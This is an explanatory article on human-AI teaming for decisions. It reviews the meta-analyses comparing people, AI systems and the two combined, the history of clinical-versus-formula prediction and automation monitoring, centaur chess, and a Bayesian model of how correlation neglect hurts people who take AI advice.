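# Human-AI teaming: how people and AI systems make judgements and decisions together

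## What does it mean for a person and an AI system to decide together?

Human-AI teaming is the practice of having people and AI systems work on the same decisions, and the field that studies how well this works. Researchers have studied it in hospitals, armed forces, emergency services, companies and schools. They mostly want to know whether the person and the AI system decide better together than either would alone, and if not, why not.

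Suppose a radiologist is checking a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for signs of cancer. She is inclined to call the scan normal, but a program displays a score of 82 out of 100 beside the image, its estimate of how suspicious the scan looks. She can look again, change her mind or ignore the score.

### Four ways to share a decision

Here the program advises and the radiologist decides. This is usually called *assistance*, meaning that a person sees something the AI produced before making up her mind. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gathered 106 experiments on people working with AI. In more than 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so published claims about "human-AI teams" are mostly about people taking advice from AI.

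The hospital could instead have the program file every scan that scores below 5 as normal and have the radiologist read the rest. This is *routing* (some papers call it deferral or delegation), in which each case goes to either the person or the AI, usually depending on how confident one of them is. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, give the example of a bank where software scores the risk of every loan application and human officers decide the borderline ones.

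The hospital could also get two separate opinions and combine them with a formula. Suppose the radiologist, who never sees the program's score, puts the chance of cancer at 20%, and the program puts it at 60%. The formula averages the two to get 40%, without anyone discussing the disagreement, and the hospital recalls every patient above a fixed threshold. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes the gains from this kind of statistical combination as well documented, whereas researchers understand much less about when people benefit from looking at an AI's output and responding to it.

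Finally, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) might read the scan, compare it with earlier ones, write the report and book the follow-up appointment, leaving the radiologist to approve the result or send it back. She still formally makes the decision, but she spends her day checking finished work, which is a different job from reading scans.

Not everyone would call all of these teams. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review of the competing definitions, cites one by O'Neill and colleagues that requires the people to recognise the machine as a team member. A radiologist and the AI that puts a number beside her screen probably don't meet that requirement. Gonzalez and colleagues require only that people and AI agents work interdependently towards shared objectives, and they add that the word "team" doesn't imply the machine is human-like.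 The looser definition is more useful, if only because the strict one would exclude much of the evidence.

### Better than whom?

Suppose the radiologist alone gets 70 of every 100 scans right, the program alone gets 80, and the radiologist with the program gets 76. She does better with the program than without it, which is called *augmentation*. But the pair does worse than the program alone, so there is no *synergy*, which requires the pair to do better than either would alone. Many papers call synergy "complementarity", a usage that *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) traces to work by Bansal and colleagues in 2021.

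Suppose that, working separately, the radiologist and the program are both right on 62 scans, only she is right on 8, only the program is right on 18, and both are wrong on 12. They disagree on 26 scans. She would score 80 if she always followed the program, and 88 if she always knew which of them to believe. Her actual score of 76 means she settled 14 of the 26 disagreements correctly, about as many as she would have by tossing a coin. Synergy in this example can come only from the 8 scans that she gets right and the program misses, and she can use them only if she can tell them apart from the 18 that only the program gets right.

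Some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone, and others don't. Vaccaro and colleagues describe three experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, which is clear synergy.

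Cleotilde Gonzalez, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said on the podcast Humans + AI (*Cleotilde Gonzalez on human-AI complementary intelligence, theory of mind in teams*, 2026) that augmentation is good to have but leaves open the awkward question of why to keep the person if the AI does better alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many studies achieved augmentation because they gave people an AI more accurate than they were, so anyone could improve by copying all of its answers.

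Vaccaro and colleagues consider augmentation the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They also point out that average accuracy can hide what matters most. A radiologist who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if she catches a few rare, disastrous errors.

### Ground truth, reliance and the rest of the vocabulary

Scoring decisions this way requires someone to eventually find out who was right. For the mammogram, a biopsy or a few more years of follow-up will usually show whether there was a cancer. The correct answer that researchers score a decision against, where one exists, is called the *ground truth*.

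A *judgement call* is a decision with more than one defensible answer, such as whether to perform a biopsy on a frail woman of 88 with a faint shadow on her scan. Two careful doctors can agree on every probability and still recommend different things, and later findings may not prove either of them wrong. The same task often involves both judgement calls and questions with a correct answer. Clinicians differ in how they weigh false alarms against missed cases, as Gonzalez and colleagues note, so someone has to choose the score at which even a highly accurate program raises the alarm. Experiments have mostly used questions that are easy to mark. About 85% of the results Vaccaro and colleagues collected came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of options.

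*Reliance* is how far a person's final decision follows the AI's advice. If the radiologist gives in to the 82 and the breast is healthy, that is over-reliance, following advice that is wrong. If she dismisses the 82 and there is a tumour, that is under-reliance, rejecting advice that is right. Her overall rate of agreement with the program reveals neither, since she could agree with it 80% of the time and pick exactly the wrong 80%. (Over-reliance on machines in particular often goes by the name "automation bias".)

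*Calibration* is how closely a person's or program's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated program reports 90% confidence, it is correct about nine times in ten. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A program that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is mediocre but perfectly calibrated, so its user knows how much to rely on its advice. Routing decisions by confidence goes wrong if either the person or the AI is badly calibrated. Much of the literature also uses "calibrated trust" to mean trust that matches the AI's actual reliability.

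Experiments measure success in different units (percentage correct, size of error, a quality rating), so researchers often compare them using *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose people alone average 70 correct answers, people working with an AI system average 76, and individual scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 12. Then g is 6 divided by 12, or 0.5, less a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means that the combination did worse than whatever it was compared with. On average, the same experiments show a positive g when the combination is compared with people alone and a negative g when it is compared with the better of the person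 or the AI system working alone.

### The clinician against the formula

The oldest root of the field is a dispute among psychologists over whether expert judgement or simple formulas predict better. In 1954 Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies comparing the two. The earliest dated from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined 3,000 parolees in Illinois. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting which men would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left a sizeable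 fraction of cases undecided.

Meehl found about 20 studies comparing experts with formulas. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula equalled or beat the expert in all of them. By 1996 there were 136 studies, on subjects ranging from psychiatric diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win for one side only if the gap was roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won 64, the experts won 8, and 64 were ties. The formulas did not win by having more information, since the experts never had less than the formula and in most of the studies had all its data and more.

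Robyn Dawes argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that even a formula that gives every factor equal weight beats clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome from numerical facts. According to Recht (2025), this advantage depends on three conditions: the problem has a small set of possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and predictions are scored on average over many cases. Under those conditions, Recht argues, statistical rules win almost by definition. The conditions may not hold when a doctor is working out what is troubling an unusual patient.

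Grove and Meehl dismissed the reply from clinicians, who said they used both methods and saw nothing to fight about. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts failure, the school must still either admit the applicant or not. Somebody has to settle the disagreement, as with the 26 scans in the example above. Grove and Meehl did allow one kind of cooperation, in which a clinician's impression of a patient goes into the formula as one more fact.

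### The operator who only watches

Engineers came to the problem after they had already handed most of the work to machines. In factories and cockpits, automatic systems ran the process while a human operator stood by in case of trouble. By the 1980s, researchers in *human factors*, the study of how people work with equipment, had gathered a good deal of evidence on the effects of this arrangement. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) brought that evidence together.

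Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may be a beginner again when the process starts running abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Experiments on vigilance have also shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

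Bainbridge thought another difficulty was more serious. The company installed the automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check its work. When a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't verify its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. The radiologist who approves an agent's reports may have time to reread the scan, but if she rereads every one, the agent saves her little time. Bainbridge mentions an early study of this problem, in which performance got worse with computer help because operators still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

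The standard method at the time for dividing tasks between people and machines was the "Fitts list", which set out what each does best. Bainbridge, following other writers, judged it no longer sufficient because it did not cover how people and machines would work together, or how people would stay skilled at a job made up of whatever tasks were not automated.

### What happened to the chess teams

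The most hopeful precedent came from chess. In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program (an *engine*) during the game. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that the later freestyle format was a separate development. It allowed whole teams to enter, with several engines and any human help they liked. Players called such a team a "centaur". Eight large freestyle tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008, and two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), the centaurs of those years outperformed both the best humans and the best machines.

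Even at its height, the freestyle teams' lead over computers seems to have depended on how it was measured. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later and stronger engine to grade moves from those tournaments and from games between computers in the same years, with about as many performances of each kind. Freestyle teams supplied 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger engine's choice of move. When performances were ranked by the average size of their errors, the teams came out slightly behind the computers. Regan measured the quality of moves, not who won.

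The advantage of adding a person to a chess engine did not last. *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported doubts that people added anything in a ninety-minute game, though they still seemed to help when they had a day for each move. In a freestyle event in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best centaur, a team of human and engine, came third. People had often contributed by choosing between engines that recommended different moves, and Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that makes this choice instead.

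A weaker partner can still contribute to a team. Shoresh paired a program that imitates human players with a much stronger chess engine and found a large potential gain from combining them, provided the team used each one's moves in the right positions. A network trained to choose between them did so better than a chess expert. The human style of play therefore still helped the team, but the person deciding when to use it could be replaced. Any finding of synergy applies only to a particular pair of partners with a particular amount of time, and it may no longer hold when one of them improves.

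### A current map of the field

A framework that Gonzalez and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026 divides a team's work into reasoning, memory and attention, and adds a layer of governance, meaning the rules about who does what and when to escalate a problem. It lists the strengths and weaknesses of people and AI under each heading. On attention, for example, software can scan for trouble without tiring but copes badly with unfamiliar situations, while people miss routine signals but are good at noticing odd ones. On reasoning, AI can track goals and flag inconsistencies, but people must keep authority over consequential decisions because only people can bear responsibility for them. The framework therefore recommends that teams state their goals and limits, assign roles, settle in advance when someone must question the AI's output, keep shared records, and train the people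 and the system together.

Parts of this look like a longer Fitts list. The governance layer and the joint training are meant to answer Bainbridge's complaint, but only experiments can settle whether they are sufficient, and the paper offers a vocabulary and design principles with no new data. Its most testable claim is that the largest gains come in complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different errors, as with the 8 scans that only the radiologist got right. By the paper's own account, much of the evidence for complementarity comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes, and it is uncertain how far those results apply to high-stakes work that goes on for years.

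## Do people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone?

In the experiments that researchers have pooled so far, people working with an AI system did better on average than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The results varied a lot, though, and some researchers think the experiments never gave people a fair chance.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

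A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people and AI performed separately and together. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74. Many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored it in several ways, so they obtained 370 effect sizes from the 74 papers, each representing one comparison expressed as Hedges' g. Most of the AI systems were older kinds that might classify an image or predict a number but couldn't hold a conversation.

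The combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the combination scored about 8 points above people alone and about 3 points below the better partner. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone called this the team's "most surprising finding", since many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

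The estimate is fairly robust, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single result, experiment or paper is left out. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked for publication bias, the tendency for exciting results to be published more often than dull ones, which often shows up as suspiciously large effects in small experiments. They found no sign of it for synergy but some for augmentation, so the true augmentation effect may be somewhat lower than 0.64.

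The average effect of −0.23 combines two different situations. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54), although people in those experiments did much better with the AI's help than people alone (g = 0.74). Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but their data can't test this directly.

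The overall average of −0.23 depends partly on which AI systems researchers paired with which people. A rough calculation, ignoring how the model weights each result, illustrates this. Averaging 0.46 (where people were stronger) and −0.54 (where the AI was stronger) gives −0.23 if people were stronger in about three results out of ten. If researchers had picked tasks where people were stronger a little over half the time, the overall average would have been positive.

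Synergy also varied with the type of task, averaging −0.27 on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the creation average came from only 34 effect sizes and its interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true average could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit a partnership because it combines parts that need insight with a lot of routine work that a machine can do. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, and they suggested that researchers spend less effort on both.

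### The same question for generative AI

There was some reason to hope the losses were already fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people check the work of AI systems, points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found neither an overall gain nor an overall loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

In October 2026 the same three researchers published a second meta-analysis, covering only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and AI agents did nearly all the work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. Whenever a paper passed full review, an agent added everything it cited and everything that cited it, which expanded the list to 15,495 records. A screening agent judged titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A reviewing agent tried to find and read the full text of each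 and accepted 420. An agent then extracted the averages, standard deviations, sample sizes and features of each experiment, such as the type of task. The process repeats on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new papers come out.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | mostly older kinds | generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
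| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 171 |

Hardly any study appears in both collections, so the later analysis is close to a replication on new data. Its synergy estimate looks worse than the earlier one, but the two intervals overlap heavily, and the estimate shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The losses seem to persist with generative AI, though there isn't good evidence that it has made them larger.

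The evidence for that conclusion is limited, however. The 1,955 effect sizes come from 451 experiments, and only 54 of those tested the AI by itself. In the other 88%, nobody can tell whether the person and AI together did better than the AI would have done alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the 54 may differ from the rest in ways that affect the result.

The encouraging 2024 finding of synergy when the person was the stronger party also looks less secure. In those older experiments, people with AI showed a gain of 0.46 over the person alone, which counts as synergy because the person was the better of the two. In the newer experiments, people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Creative work is also absent from the associations with synergy that *AutoAnalysis* describes.

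In the newer analysis, experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task showed more augmentation and more synergy than the others. The 2024 collection had only three such experiments, with an average effect of 0.22 and an interval (−0.42 to 0.87) too wide to show whether the effect was positive or negative. The newer result for synergy has a p-value of 0.031, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of features they tested. Testing ten irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive. They call these analyses exploratory and note that experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways, so the result is a good lead for an experiment but does not yet show that dividing the work helps.

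As what they call a sanity check, the researchers reviewed the coding agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. They also had a second agent, built on a different company's model, re-examine random samples of 30. In these samples, it agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

The screening agent rejected about 84% of all records, and the reviewing agent rejected about 83% of the rest. If the audited samples resembled the whole, an auditor that rejected everything would have had nearly as high an agreement rate. The agreement rates are therefore weak evidence about how many eligible studies the agents missed. The check of the extracted numbers is more reassuring because it found no errors in 30 papers, although that result is still compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten.

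A more basic limitation of both meta-analyses is that results vary between their experiments far more than chance would produce. I², the percentage of the variation between results that doesn't come from sampling error, was 97.7% for synergy in the 2024 meta-analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 one. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in any particular hospital or office.

### Experiments where the pair did win

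Some recent experiments with language models have found clear synergy. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a chatbot. People alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 71% right alone, and people working with it did better than that. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got only 39% right alone but still raised people's scores by about 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, and that improvement can't have come from copying its answers.

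In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), whether people improved on a language model's performance at the same task depended on how they shared the work with it. The 69 participants played a game in which they decided how much stock to order. The model, working from a standard ordering formula, earned an average score of 0.482 without human help. People who had only the formula scored 0.466, and people who also saw the model's recommendation and reasoning before ordering scored 0.534. When people could only give the model general guidance every few rounds, the score was 0.464, below what the model achieved alone.

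It is unclear how much weight to give such cases. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical case studies and found that a large advantage for the AI can prevent synergy, because people then do less to correct its errors. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, and a person can add less as a model gets closer to a perfect score on questions like these.

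### Did people get a chance to learn?

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong, according to Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They went back to the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded how each had treated its participants. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave that kind of feedback, and they accounted for 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

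Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in the studies with and without feedback. It averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, but both intervals reached zero and so did the interval for the difference between them. The clearer pattern involved explanations of the AI's answers:

| | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
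| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Difference | 0.60 | 0 to 0.94 | |

A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the model's assumptions. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The proposed reason is that explanations help only if people can learn, over many cases, which ones tend to accompany wrong answers. Without feedback, an explanation may just make a wrong answer more persuasive.

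This would also account for why explanations seemed useless in the 2024 analysis, which combined both kinds of study. But the evidence that explanations with feedback produce synergy is weak. The interval includes zero, and the 24 effect sizes come from only four papers. One of the four, by Bansal and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people judged product reviews and answered law school admission test questions with an AI's advice. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed that experiment to test whether its results would hold for new questions of the same type. The finding that people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone held up for the reviews but not for the law school questions.

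None of the 74 studies compared feedback with no feedback within a single experiment. The studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as by using easier tasks or better-motivated participants. Berger and colleagues reran their analysis once for each feature coded in the 2024 meta-analysis, and the effects kept the same direction every time. That rules out some explanations but not all. They say that their results are correlational and that causal claims need new experiments.

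They also think their estimate could be too low, because most studies averaged results over all the cases, including early ones, before people had time to learn. In three datasets that recorded decisions in order, people learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely, provided that they had informative signals. This suggests that losses from teaming may shrink with experience. It is weaker evidence for synergy, because a person who learns to copy a stronger AI matches its performance rather than exceeding it.

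Feedback is also easier to give in a laboratory than at work. A radiologist may wait years to learn that she missed a tumour, and a manager who rejects a job applicant may never learn how well that person would have done. Stefan Herzog, one of the study's leaders, says in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot could offer personalised explanations, but that its answers can be wrong and so don't count as independent feedback.

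### Could anyone have answered well?

A related complaint is that many experiments asked questions that even a perfect reasoner could have answered correctly only by luck. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision bad only if the participant had enough information to work out a better one. For example, if the forecast gives a high chance of rain, taking an umbrella is the right choice even if the day turns out dry. The paper appeared in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

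Their main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is late or turn down one that would have been on time. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed and shows its confidence. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. The confidence figure is also ambiguous. It might mean that the AI is usually right about flights like this one, or that it is usually right when it predicts a delay for such a flight, and the right decision can depend on which it means.

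If someone with no better information follows the AI on all 20 flights, about four of those decisions will turn out wrong. A researcher who compares the decisions with what happened will record those four as over-reliance, even though following the AI may have been the best policy available. The label describes only how the decision turned out, so showing that the person made a mistake takes a further argument.

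Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 39 used tasks with a right answer and some uncertainty about it, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best response in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions. In 25 of the 39, researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one they used to reward participants. Someone paid a flat fee, for example, has no particular reason to aim for the accuracy that researchers measure.

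This criticism does not overturn the meta-analyses. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that people were more accurate with an AI than without it, even if the task was badly specified. The −0.23 is also a comparison of scores, so it still describes what happened. But the criticism casts doubt on the explanation that people are poor at using advice. Some of the shortfall may have arisen because experimenters withheld information that a sensible person would have needed, and nobody has worked out how much.

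### A bar chosen after the fact

Researchers can tell which partner is "the better of the two" only after scoring both. Before then, somebody has to guess. The radiologist and the program from the earlier example scored 70 and 80 alone and 76 together, so the pair fails the test. But a hospital that didn't know which was better and chose between them by tossing a coin would expect a score of 75, so the pair would have been a slightly better choice. Once a trial has shown the hospital that the program is better, this reason for choosing the pair no longer applies.

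Chance also inflates the score that the pair has to beat. Suppose that the person and the AI would each score 75% in the long run, and that an experiment measures each score with a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 76.7%, because one partner will look better by luck. (When the partners are equally good and the errors independent, the expected excess is the standard error divided by the square root of π.) A pair whose true score is 76% has a small but real synergy, but its measured score would on average be lower than the better partner's, so it would appear to have failed.

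The distortion is largest when the partners are equally good and shrinks as the gap between them grows. With 30 people in each group, it is at most about 0.1 in units of g. It could explain some of an average like −0.23, but far from all of it, and very little of the −0.54 in experiments where the AI was stronger.

In other respects the test is too easy to pass. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that an incompetent person and a bad AI can pass by being less bad together. It also objects that the test ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort it took. A pair that beats the AI by half a point after spending ten times as long on each case still passes.

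Averaging over people can make synergy appear where no individual achieved it. Suppose half the participants score 60 alone, the other half score 90, and the AI scores 80. The weaker half copy the AI and get 80, while the stronger half ignore it and stay at 90. Together they average 85, which beats both the AI's 80 and the 75 that people average alone, yet no individual beat both the AI and their own score alone. Baek and colleagues worried about this in their stock-ordering game. They couldn't observe the same person with and without the AI on the same problem, so they used the spread of scores in the groups with and without AI to calculate the minimum share of people who did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. That minimum ranged from 30% to 60%, depending on the problem.

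A much higher standard compares the pair with someone who knows whom to believe in every case. Choosing perfectly between the radiologist and the program would score 88, against 80 for the program alone. When Riedl and Weidmann applied this standard to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people had achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought. No one can be expected to meet this standard, but it shows how much there is to gain, which checking only whether the pair beat its better member would not.

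### When augmentation is the more useful question

The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital that must have a radiologist sign every report needs to know whether she reads scans better with the AI than without it. The AI's solo score doesn't affect that choice, and the evidence for augmentation (the pair does better than the person alone) is much stronger than the evidence for synergy (the pair does better than either alone). A company that already runs a capable AI system and is deciding whether to pay someone to review its output should compare the pair with the AI alone. Only an organisation that is free to use the person, the AI or both needs to compare the pair with the better of the two.

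Augmentation is also the only available measure for work that an AI system cannot do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out such tasks in 2024, along with tasks that neither partner can do alone, because there was no solo score to compare with. Their estimate of synergy therefore comes entirely from work that AI could already do alone, where a human partner is easiest to replace.

Measuring the AI alone is still worthwhile whenever possible, because otherwise an employer can't tell whether people are collaborating with the AI or just copying it. Michelle Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and she recommends randomised tests that compare the person, the AI and the combination on the organisation's own tasks. Because published results differ so much, an organisation would learn more from such a test than from the pooled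 average.

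## Why can good advice make a decision-maker worse?

In the pooled experiments, people working with an AI system did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Part of the reason may be mathematical, since combining two opinions well requires knowing how much they rest on the same evidence. People usually don't know this, even when the AI is accurate and they take its advice seriously.

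### Extra information and how people use it

Extra information can't make a perfect reasoner worse off on average, because she can always ignore it. Any harm must therefore come from the way a person uses it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put this as an equation. The change in a person's performance when she sees an AI's advice equals the most that a perfect reasoner could gain from the advice, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than the possible gain, she would have done better without the AI. (The equation holds for squared error and some other standard ways of scoring predictions, though not for simple percentage correct.)

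The possible gain depends on how much information the AI adds to what the person already has, which can be very different from how accurate the AI is. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 patients, the doctor flags 70 who are ill and 999 who are healthy, so a patient the doctor flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the AI uses entirely separate evidence, about 49 ill patients and 10 healthy ones will be flagged by both, and a patient with two flags has an 83% chance of being ill.

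Now suppose the AI reads the same test result as the doctor and flags the same patients. Its flag adds no information, so the chance of illness is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the flag for an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83%. She may then treat all 1,069 flagged patients, of whom 999 are healthy, instead of waiting for better evidence as she would have done without the AI.

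Her mistake is *correlation neglect*, treating two opinions as independent when they rest on shared evidence. Radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues made the same mistake, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

### A model of the pair

The same six researchers later developed a version for yes-or-no decisions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They treat the evidence on a question as a pool of separate cues. Each cue points towards the right answer on average, but any one of them can mislead. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and they may share a few. Each adds up their own cues to get a score, which is positive if the evidence favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no".

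Five quantities describe the pair:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau_H$ | human capability | the number of cues the person has, times how informative each one is |
| $\tau_A$ | AI capability | the same for the AI |
| $\lambda$ | information overlap | the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, from 0 to 1 |
| $\alpha$ | awareness | the share of the overlap that the person notices; 0 is complete correlation neglect |
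| $\beta$ | trust | how much the person scales the AI's evidence up or down; 1 is full trust, and below 1 is distrust |

Each of them working alone is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau/2})$, using their own $\tau$. The function $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal distribution, so $\Phi(0)$ is 50%, $\Phi(1)$ is 84.1% and $\Phi(2)$ is 97.7%.

When they work together, the person multiplies her own score by a weight $w_H$ and the AI's score by a weight $w_A$, adds the two and answers "yes" if the total is positive. The pair is right with probability $\Phi(r)$, where

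$$r = \frac{\tau_H w_H + \tau_A w_A}{\sqrt{2\tau_H w_H^2 + 2\tau_A w_A^2 + 4\lambda\tau_A w_H w_A}}$$

The top line is how far the total leans towards the right answer on average. The bottom line is how much the total varies by chance from one question to the next. Its last term is the variation added by overlap. When a shared cue misleads the person, it also misleads the AI, so the total includes the error twice.

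The weights depend on what the person believes about the overlap:

$$w_H = \frac{\tau_H - \tau_A\alpha\lambda}{\tau_H - \tau_A\alpha^2\lambda^2}, \qquad w_A = \beta\,\frac{\tau_H(1-\alpha\lambda)}{\tau_H - \tau_A\alpha^2\lambda^2}$$

A perfect reasoner has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. A decision-maker with complete correlation neglect has $\alpha = 0$, so $w_H$ is 1 and $w_A$ is $\beta$. She gives the AI's evidence the same weight however much it repeats what she already knows.

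A person with capability 2 is right 84.1% of the time alone, and an AI with capability 1 is right 76.0% of the time. If the person trusts the AI fully and neglects the overlap completely, the formula reduces to $r = 3/\sqrt{6 + 4\lambda}$. When their evidence doesn't overlap, $r$ is 1.22 and the pair is right 89.0% of the time. When the person already has all of the AI's evidence, $r$ is 0.95 and the pair is right 82.9% of the time, which is worse than the person alone. The pair does better than the person alone only if the overlap is below 75%. A perfect reasoner facing complete overlap would give the AI no weight and stay at 84.1%.

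### When the pair, the person or the AI does best

Kong and colleagues use the formula to work out whether the person, the AI or the pair does best for each combination of AI capability and overlap. Under complete correlation neglect and full trust, the pair always beats the person alone when the overlap is 50% or less. Above 50%, the pair beats the person only if $\tau_A$ is greater than $(2\lambda - 1)\tau_H$, so the more the evidence overlaps, the stronger the AI has to be before it helps. A strong enough AI does better alone than the pair does.

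With the same person as before and an overlap of 90%, the formula gives these figures:

| AI capability | AI alone | Person alone | Pair | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | person |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 83.1% | person |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 84.1% | 83.4% | person |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% | pair |
| 2.2 | 85.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% | AI |

The pair does better only when the AI's own accuracy is between about 81.4% and 85.0%. That range narrows as overlap increases and disappears when overlap is complete.

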